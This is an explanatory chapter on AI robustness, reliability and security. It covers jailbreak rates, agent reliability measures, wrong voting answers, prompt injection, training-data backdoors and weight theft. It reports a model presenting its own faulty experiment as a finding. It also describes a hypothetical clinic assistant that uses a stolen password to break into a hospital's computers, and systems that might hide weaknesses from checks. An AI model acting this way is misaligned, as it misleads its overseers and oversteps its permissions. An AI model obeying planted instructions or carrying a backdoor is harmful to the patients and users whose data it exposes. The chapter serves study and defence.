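The last two costs, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower limits because the testers found no attack they could price. The testers also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which can be much more powerful. This omission probably explains why GPT-5.6 did well on this test and badly elsewhere. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI reported in its documentation that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before the model's release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

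Low success rates can also mislead, because an attacker can try again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give an attacker a 51% chance against the first model and a 95% chance against the second. Real attempts are not independent, and the company may ban the account well before the fiftieth. But sending more messages within a single conversation often helps the attacker too. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a comparison of 15 models, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with one message and 24.68% over several. Against three Amazon models, attacks succeeded less often over several messages than with one.

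### Whether more capable models are more robust

Larger models tend to cope better with inputs that differ by chance. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared image models on altered pictures. Failure rates fell from nearly 50% for smaller models such as ResNet50 to below 15% for the very large DINOv2-G, and each tenfold increase in size was associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points. Despite the paper's title, these averages mostly cover random noise, shapes laid over the picture and standard collections of altered images, so they measure robustness to chance variation more than to a determined attacker.

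Language models show a similar effect. They read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on maths problems in several languages, with the text divided either normally or at random into unusual pieces. The models all scored 44 to 45 on normally divided text. The unusual divisions lowered the smallest model's performance by 21% and the largest model's by 16%. In this test, the largest model was therefore more robust than the smallest, though hardly any better at maths on normal text.

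Evidence is mixed on whether larger or more capable models are more robust to hostile inputs. The UK AI Security Institute calculated from a public competition in attacking AI agents that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on that competition, notes that GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examined three sizes of a model that scores other models' answers. The middle size was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack worked better on larger models.

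*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from tests of 21 language models, which had to learn a task from examples in a prompt that an adversary had altered. Robustness rose with capacity, which the paper calculates by adding up a figure for each layer rather than by counting weights. A model with 3 billion weights in 36 layers therefore had more capacity than one with 7 billion in 28, and it was slightly more robust. Models that did the task badly without interference had almost no robustness, so a certain level of ability may be necessary for resisting attacks. The experiment doesn't show that this ability is enough, because the adversary could alter the prompt only within set limits, whereas someone inventing a new jailbreak has much more freedom.

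Making a model more capable should protect better against accidental failures than against deliberate attacks. Suppose a better model fails on one wording in 10,000, where its predecessor failed on one in 100. People who happen on wordings at random will see a hundredth as many failures. An attacker whose program tries wordings at a cent each will pay $100 on average to find a failure, instead of $1. Improvements of that size make accidents rare, but they stop only attackers who have very little money or whose accounts the company closes before they find a failure.

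Safeguards have improved across some generations of models. The security firm 0DIN had 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, as Hall reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026), though the firm lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing. Those models also became more capable, so it is unclear from the counts how much of the drop came from capability and how much from Anthropic's work on safeguards. A comparison of two versions of Grok suggests that work on safeguards matters more. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 no longer had Grok 4.3's weaknesses in biology but had as many or more in every other area. The UK AI Security Institute likewise attributes differences in robustness mainly to how much effort companies put into defences. It warns that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if the model monitoring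 it is too weak to follow the conversation.

One way round that mismatch is to have the capable model do the monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude to assess each conversation for harm straight after it replies. With Fable 5, this method flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 1% of harmless ones. That false-alarm rate would be far too high for automatic refusals, but it is more tolerable when a flag only prompts a closer look. The assessments improve as the models do, so greater capability does help against adversaries here, provided that somebody builds the check. Anthropic has not relied on such gains arriving by themselves, and on 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep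 pace (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

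## Reliability in ordinary use

An AI system is reliable if it performs its task consistently, for a stated time or number of steps, under stated conditions. Aviation and other older branches of engineering express reliability as the probability that a system will do this without failure. A pump might have a 99% chance of running for a year on clean water and a much lower chance on seawater.

This definition is hard to apply to AI agents, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will encounter, so there is no fixed mix of tasks for calculating a failure rate. People may also disagree about what counts as a failure, since an agent can get the right result in an unsafe way. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure several narrower properties.

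Reliability differs from average accuracy. Suppose the clinic's assistant books 95% of appointments correctly. If it fails only on appointments that need an interpreter, the clerks can book those themselves, but if the failures are random, they have to check every booking. Reliability also differs from robustness, since it covers errors on familiar forms.

A reliable system can still do harm. If the clinic enters the wrong address for a specialist, a perfectly reliable assistant will send all of that specialist's referrals there. An assistant that often fails to open a file and asks a clerk for help is unreliable, but it does little damage beyond wasting time.

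### Long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. At 99% per step, the agent completes a 100-step job without error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To complete 99% of such jobs without error, it would need to get 99.99% of steps right, which is a hundredth of the original error rate.

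Catching errors greatly raises the success rate. Suppose a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, and the agent repeats the step until its work passes. About 0.1% of steps then end in an error, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

This works only if a fresh attempt is likely to go better. If the agent misreads the same line every time, it can only stop and ask for help. It would complete 37% of jobs correctly, stop in just under 60%, and finish with an unnoticed error in about 4%. Without the check, it would deliver faulty work 63% of the time. The check makes the agent much safer here, but it doesn't increase the number of jobs completed correctly. The check also has to come before any step the agent can't undo, such as sending an email.

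Errors that occur together can help or hurt. Suppose all the errors fall in 1% of jobs, perhaps because those jobs rely on a corrupted file. The agent still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it now completes 99% of jobs.

Shared errors do make checking less effective when several models check one another. If three models each make errors on 1% of steps independently, two or more of them will be wrong on the same step only 0.03% of the time, and a majority vote would complete 97% of 100-step jobs without an error. If they are all wrong on the same steps, voting is no better than using one model. Rabanser and colleagues warn that agents often share training data and fail in similar ways, and that one agent can make something up and the next can accept it as a premise.

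METR measures how AI models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

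METR derives the 80% horizon from the same curve, and it is always much shorter than the 50% horizon. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. These figures are only illustrations, because METR fits its curve to results instead of assuming a constant failure rate. But they show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to the work an agent can do unsupervised.

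METR's figures also lag behind the newest models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it skips some releases for lack of capacity, and Metavert found in October 2026 that the last logged update was from May. METR (2026) also acknowledged in January that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that were too hard for the latest models.

### Measures beyond the average

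Two assistants with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. In the table, assistant A always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest, while assistant B has a 60% chance of success at every task.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five tries | 60% | 99% |
| Success in all five tries | 60% | 8% |
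| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Researchers write the second measure as pass@k and the third as pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k suits work where a good attempt is easy to recognise, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. Pass^k is more relevant to an assistant that answers patients directly, because each patient gets only one of the attempts.

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by taking the success rate p over repeated runs of each task, calculating (2p − 1)², and averaging the results across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The figures in the table assume many runs. The study used only five per task, and with so few, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0, so low scores make agents look somewhat more consistent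 than they are.

An agent that fails often can still be useful if it knows when it is likely to fail. Calibration measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, the work it rates as 80% certain is right 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether an agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures.

Suppose an agent reviews computer code and is right 70% of the time. If it reports 70% confidence in every review, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which reviews to check. Another agent with the same accuracy reports 95% confidence in its correct reviews and 30% in its wrong ones. It is less well calibrated but much more useful, because a person can check only the reviews with low scores. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate correct reviews from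 wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct review and 0 for a wrong one. The first agent scores 0.21 and the second 0.03, and lower is better.

None of these measures covers how bad a failure is. Two agents that organise files may both succeed 80% of the time, but one fails by misnaming folders and the other by permanently deleting documents. To account for severity, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks on which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average.

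### How reliable agents were in 2026

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 customer service tasks for a simulated airline. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

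Over those two years accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and very small on the general ones. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

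Models became noticeably better at estimating how often they would succeed (calibration), especially Claude models. They became better at predicting which tasks they would fail (discrimination) on the airline tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models got worse. Most models performed well when tools broke, but several did much worse on the general tasks when the researchers reworded the request. Newer models broke fewer rules in the airline test, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

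The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, so it covers more than reliability in the narrow sense. The airline set had only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. Each set of tasks also used a single design for the software around the model, and a different design might give different results.

One objection to measuring reliability separately from capability is that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this only for a model that never fails. The objection also has some force for models that rarely fail, since an agent with 99% average accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96. At 60% accuracy, however, consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, and many agents still fail often enough that their accuracy doesn't show how consistent they are.

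Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its employees' work, using 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the models' work against the standards Epoch sets for its staff, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

The best models in that trial, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. The chance of failure grows with the number of requirements, as it does with the number of steps. If a piece of work has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 98% of the time, independently, only 67% of its attempts will meet them all.

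An agent's own account of its work may not be a good check on that work. In the trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason not to rely on a model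 to check its own work.

Neither Epoch trial measured consistency directly, and rubric scores don't measure how often a model succeeds. But Epoch had already dropped one simple task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step, where some failures are acceptable because a person can spot a bad chart at a glance.

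### Wrong answers about voting

A voter who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline may have no easy way to spot a wrong answer. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The researchers asked common questions taken word for word from Google's search suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that by late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 closely contested races.

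In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9% of all answers, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About four in ten of the faulty answers were therefore serious, which a count of errors alone would not have shown.

Reliability varied more by chatbot than by question. Gardner reports that a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or out-of-date information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Reliability also varied by language, with 32% of voting questions in Spanish leading to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

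McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic objected that part of the research had used Claude's developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had compared that interface with the website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

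In a separate experiment, NPR asked five chatbots which candidates a set of invented voters should vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts every one except Gemini gave lists to some of the voters. OpenAI objected that the experiment sought to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection bears on how often this happens to real people, but a rule against recommending candidates is still unreliable if it gives way when a user claims to be in a hurry.

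Old training data explains some errors of this kind. A model doesn't know about events after its training unless it looks them up, so Anthropic (2026) used more than 600 prompts to test whether election questions made Claude search the web. Searching helps only if the pages it finds are accurate. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test in which six chatbots made more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. The chatbots often made mistakes because they cited inaccurate websites that had apparently been written with AI. A voter who checks one chatbot's answer with another may therefore get the same error from the same page.

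### Random and systematic errors

Repeated runs can show whether a model fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used them to divide a model's errors into bias, the error in its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a model writes a program in each run, and the program scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If 90% of the programs pass, the average score is 0.9. The bias is 0.1, so bias² is 0.01. The variance is 0.09, which is 90% of the total error of 0.1. Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence".

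The researchers ran at least 30 samples per question with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI system should behave. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although the models were about equally accurate on both.

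The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced systematic error (bias) much faster than random error (variance), so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

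Averaging several answers divided the variance by their number and left bias unchanged. In the program example, averaging nine independent scores would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01. But if the model failed the test every time, all the error would be bias, and averaging wouldn't reduce it. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this forecast is weaker than the evidence for the measurements. Error-incoherence is a share of a model's error, so it can rise while the model improves. A model that passes the test in 10% of runs has an error-incoherence of 10%, compared with 90% for the much better model in the example.

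Bias is also different from having a wrong goal. A model that doesn't know a fact may give the same wrong answer every time while trying to give the right one. Conversely, a system can pursue one goal in many ways. The queue-clearing assistant might send a record on Monday and delete an unanswered letter on Tuesday, and its behaviour could appear as scatter in a measure of outcomes.

Most importantly, the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not given the models a seriously mistaken objective for those tasks. The experiments therefore had little chance of detecting a model that had learned the wrong goal from badly chosen rewards. The researchers warn that this kind of bias could come to dominate as models get better at whatever their training rewards, and they recommend more work on the problem.

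### Accidents and wrong goals

The difference matters because random errors partly cancel out, while systematic ones add up. Suppose an assistant sends 10,000 bills, each wrong by £10. If the errors are equally likely to go up or down, the clinic's total will typically be off by about £1,000. If they all go up, it will be off by £100,000. Each patient's bill is still wrong by £10 in both cases. A single random error by a powerful system might still be catastrophic, which is part of the problem of AI control.

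Random failures are also easier to estimate and contain. If an agent makes an error in one run in 100, a few thousand test runs will give a good estimate of the rate, provided the tests resemble ordinary use. The operator can then add checks, shorten the tasks or require approval for anything irreversible. A system with the wrong goal may pass the same tests because behaving well in them serves that goal, and if it understands the checks, it may look for a way round them.

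An auditor who finds that every bill is £10 too high still can't tell from the bills whether the assistant has misread the price list or learned to increase the clinic's income. Correcting the list would help separate these explanations. An assistant that had misread it should then send correct bills, while one trying to raise income would find something else to charge for.

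## Security of the AI system itself

Security means protecting an AI system, its data and its tools from unauthorised parties. In the clinic, an outsider breached security by planting an instruction in the incoming mail. The clerk's order to send the record out was misuse, and a stronger password would not have prevented it.

### What there is to protect

Computer security traditionally aims at three properties, and *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI. Confidentiality means unauthorised people can't obtain restricted information. Integrity means they can't alter the system or its data, or make the system do something other than its job. Availability means authorised people can use the system when they need it. Each property can fail in any part of the clinic's system.

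| Part | Confidentiality fails | Integrity fails | Availability fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A thief copies the model | An intruder retrains the model to stop refusing | An intruder deletes the model |
| Training data | An outsider recovers patients' details from the model's answers | Planted documents teach the model a hidden behaviour | Corrupted data leaves the trained model useless |
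| Instructions | A rival extracts the developer's standing instructions | A letter overrides the clinic's instructions | A letter persuades the assistant not to use its search tool |
| Tools | The assistant forwards mail to an outsider | An outsider gets the assistant to cancel appointments | Planted text starts an endless task that ties up the booking system |
| Hosting | An intruder reads conversations on the server | An intruder replaces the software that runs the model | A flood of fake requests keeps the clerks out |

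*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal. Three of the four goals roughly match the table's columns. The fourth is to get past the owner's restrictions on a system's output, as a jailbreak does.

They also sort attacks by what the attacker controls: some of the training data, the documents a system reads while it runs, the model itself, or only the questions sent to it. Knowing this is often more useful to a defender than knowing the attacker's goal, because one kind of control can serve several goals. For example, a stranger who can only email the clinic controls a document that the assistant will read, which may be enough to steal a record, falsify a summary or stall the booking system.

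### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that inserts instructions into the text a model receives. For example, when a clinic's assistant processes a letter, the software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the letter into one stream of text, which the model then continues. Labels can mark where the letter begins, but the labels are also text, and nothing forces the model to treat the letter only as information. The model has been trained to follow instructions, so it may follow one in the letter.

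Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no separate channel for data, and a strict one would not suit the clinic anyway, because a patient's letter asking for a later appointment contains a request the assistant should act on. The assistant has to judge which requests a sender is entitled to make, and it can't do that from the format of the text alone.

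The attacker may be the user, but in indirect prompt injection a third party plants the malicious instructions, and the user is often the victim. Researchers have shown that planted instructions could make an email assistant forward messages to the attacker or send the malicious message to everyone in the user's contact list.

Developers can train a model to give some sources more authority than others, mark untrusted text more clearly, or add a filter that looks for planted instructions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no current defence stops every attack technique.

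Suppose a filter catches 95% of planted instructions and wrongly stops 1% of honest letters. If its errors are independent, an attacker who sends 50 different letters has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it. If the clinic receives 2,000 honest letters a day, the filter will stop about 20 of them, and a clerk will have to check those.

The filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested against jailbreaks did much better than this, but they screen for dangerous subjects such as weapons. They may not do as well against planted instructions, because a planted instruction may be just to forward an email, which is usually harmless.

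Limited permissions reduce the damage from a successful attack, not the number of attacks that succeed. In a clinic with 20,000 patients, one planted letter puts all of them at risk if the assistant can open any record, but only one if it can open only the record of the patient it is dealing with. The clinic could also let the assistant send records only to addresses already on file, so that a stranger would receive nothing. Clerks would then have to approve legitimate emails to new addresses, which would take an hour a day if there were 30 of them and each took two minutes.

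Another option is to keep untrusted text away from the model that has the tools. One model reads the letter but can only fill in a form with a patient number, a type of appointment and a date. A second model has access to the booking system but receives only the form. A planted instruction to email a record can't reach the second model because the form has no field for it, although a false date still can. The clinic pays for two models instead of one, and a person must deal with any letter that doesn't fit the form.

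In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked possible projects and placed a better system of permissions for agents third in importance. One co-author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that company's market.

### Poisoned training data

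An attacker who can't reach the running system may still be able to tamper with its training data. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so they will probably miss the backdoor.

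Developers collect much of their pre-training data from the public web. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy one of the listed domains and change its content. To guard against this, the publisher of the list can include a short code computed from the content of each page, and developers can discard any page that no longer matches its code. This check doesn't help if the attacker changed the page before the publisher computed the code.

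Earlier research assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that 420,000 tokens could be enough.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

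The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison's effect, but they also need fewer examples to learn.

The same pattern held for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and for poisoning in a later stage of training. When the researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

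The study's limits matter a great deal for real attacks. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and leading models are much larger than the study's largest, which had 13 billion weights. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as secretly sending out data. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filtering, whereas the researchers put them straight into the training data.

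Even so, the finding changes what a defence has to achieve. A larger dataset offers some protection if an attack needs a fixed share of the data, but if it needs 250 documents regardless of the dataset's size, a larger dataset only gives the attacker more places to put them. A filter that removed 90% of the poisoned documents would raise the number the attacker must plant from 250 to 2,500, which may still be feasible.

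Wrongly removing clean items does less harm when filtering training data than when filtering mail. If a dataset holds 260 million documents and a filter wrongly removes 0.1% of the clean ones, the developer loses 260,000 documents. That is far more than anyone could check by hand, but losing them will hardly affect the model, whereas the clinic can't discard letters so freely.

An attacker can also publish a ready-made model that contains a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors persisted after users had fine-tuned a model for their own purposes. Scanning the file for ordinary malware wouldn't reveal such a backdoor, because it is part of what the model has learned. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting what its output can do.

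### Theft of the weights

Weights are attractive to thieves because whoever has them can run the model cheaply without paying to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

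Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid the developer's safeguards, as can anyone who downloads published weights, but the developer may not know that the stolen copy exists.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights or get closer to stealing them. These range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. RAND then defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that a system can probably stop.

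- Level 1 stops amateurs. Measures include software updates, multifactor authentication and basic security training.
- Level 2 stops most professional hackers who are looking for easy targets. The company keeps weights only on servers, tracks every copy and has outsiders test its defences.
- Level 3 stops organised criminals and insiders such as disgruntled employees. Few people have access to the weights, they work through software that makes copying difficult, and an attacker must get through two independent layers of security.
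- Level 4 stops most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups. The company isolates the weights, bans other devices nearby and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.
- Level 5 stops the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them. Such a state can assign a dedicated team to develop methods for a single target.

The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. Copying a terabyte of weights would take about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At one megabyte per second, it would take more than 11 days, which gives guards time to notice. The slower connection could still carry well over 100,000 words of answers every second.

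A thief can also try to learn about a model by sending it questions. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have recovered one layer of some commercial models this way. This method can't produce an exact copy, but a model that behaves similarly may be all the thief needs. Companies can limit the number of questions per account, but this causes heavy users some inconvenience, and a well-funded attacker can open more accounts.

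Laboratories' actual security levels are mostly guesswork. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with some perhaps starting on parts of level 4, but stressed that this information wasn't public. If the estimate is right, many laboratories could not count on stopping one of their own employees, because level 2 doesn't cover insiders. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

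The higher levels also rest on weaker evidence. RAND's experts largely agreed about what less capable attackers can do, but disagreed much more about states, whose operations are often secret. RAND presents the measures at each level as a starting point for security teams, and a system that meets them isn't necessarily secure.

Securing a model's weights doesn't protect the ideas used to create it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival who learns a technique could save years of work, and an employee can reveal it in conversation.

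Higher insight levels are much more demanding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the first two ordinary good practice that most companies could adopt quickly. The top two may require shielded facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help, and all of them make it harder for researchers to work together.

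### The line between safety and security

Under the 2016 definitions, security is part of AI safety. Many researchers instead use "safety" more narrowly and treat security as separate. For Qi and colleagues, safety means preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, while security means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks.

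Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Alice can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message, which Bob recalculates when the message arrives to detect accidental damage. An attacker, Eve, can get around this by changing the message and attaching a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key she shares with Bob, even if Eve alters only a single word, as an accident could.

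The difference also affects how people judge a defence. Qi and colleagues explain that, because an attacker can trigger a rare fault every time, security researchers concentrate on the worst case and may largely dismiss a defence once somebody has broken it. The same defence might still prevent most accidents. Improving the worst case can even make ordinary use less safe, because training a model to resist attacks can reduce its accuracy on normal inputs.

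People can overlook either safety or security if they don't say which they mean. A US National Science Foundation funding programme for safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries. Qi and colleagues found that the technical report for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never to refer to the security of AI. Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both, which could cause confusion in international negotiations.

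The distinction may affect liability too. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company could be liable if it released a model without safeguards and the model caused harm. If the company followed best practice and a user broke through the safeguards, a court might decide that the user, rather than the company, caused the harm.

Both definitions work well for the planted letter in the clinic. The attack on the assistant was a security failure, and preventing the resulting harm to a patient was a safety goal. The dishonest clerk is harder to classify. The case fits neither of Lin and colleagues' definitions, because the harm was deliberate, which rules out safety, and the clerk used the assistant as its permissions allowed without attacking it, which rules out security. Lin and colleagues say that misuse often lies where the two fields meet, but this clerk exploited neither a safety flaw nor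 a security flaw. Qi and colleagues' definition works better here because the patient is part of the world outside the system, and the clerk's intent doesn't matter.

Some people jailbreak models (get past their safeguards) out of curiosity or for fun, so it is unclear whether they count as adversaries. A successful jailbreak may also do no harm, as when the model gives useless instructions for a bomb, but the safeguard has still failed. Qi and colleagues argue that this failure is worth studying as a security problem, since a more capable model might give instructions that work.

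The hardest case is a system that behaves like an intruder, as some models did during tests in 2026. Suppose the queue-clearing assistant finds a password in an old email and uses it to enter a hospital's computers, because deleting a referral there would shorten the clinic's queue. The hospital's staff would see this as a break-in and respond much as they would to a human hacker. But no person intended the attack, so Lin and colleagues would have to call it a safety failure at the clinic, caused by a badly chosen objective, even though the hospital needs security measures to stop it.

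Qi and colleagues' distinction would also fail if the assistant instead attacked the servers it runs on, because the system in need of protection would be the attacker. The security experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research on such attacks fifth among the most cost-effective projects.

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that AI differs from other engineering because a badly built AI system might look for weaknesses and hide them until it could exploit them, whereas a badly built bridge falls down. On this view, people who build very capable systems have to become security experts, because in making a system useful they could also make it an adversary.

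Rohin Shah, the AI researcher whose views the post discusses, replied that it would be better not to create a powerful adversary in the first place. If developers use a detector to catch dangerous systems early, it needs a very low failure rate, but it doesn't have to withstand an attack because no system is trying to defeat it yet. Shah's reply assumes that AI improves gradually. If a system became extremely capable in one step, it might work against the detector from the start.

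In the hospital's case, changing the password would lock out the assistant just as it would a human thief. But the hospital would still be running the assistant, and the assistant's developer would still have to correct the training that led it to use a stolen password.

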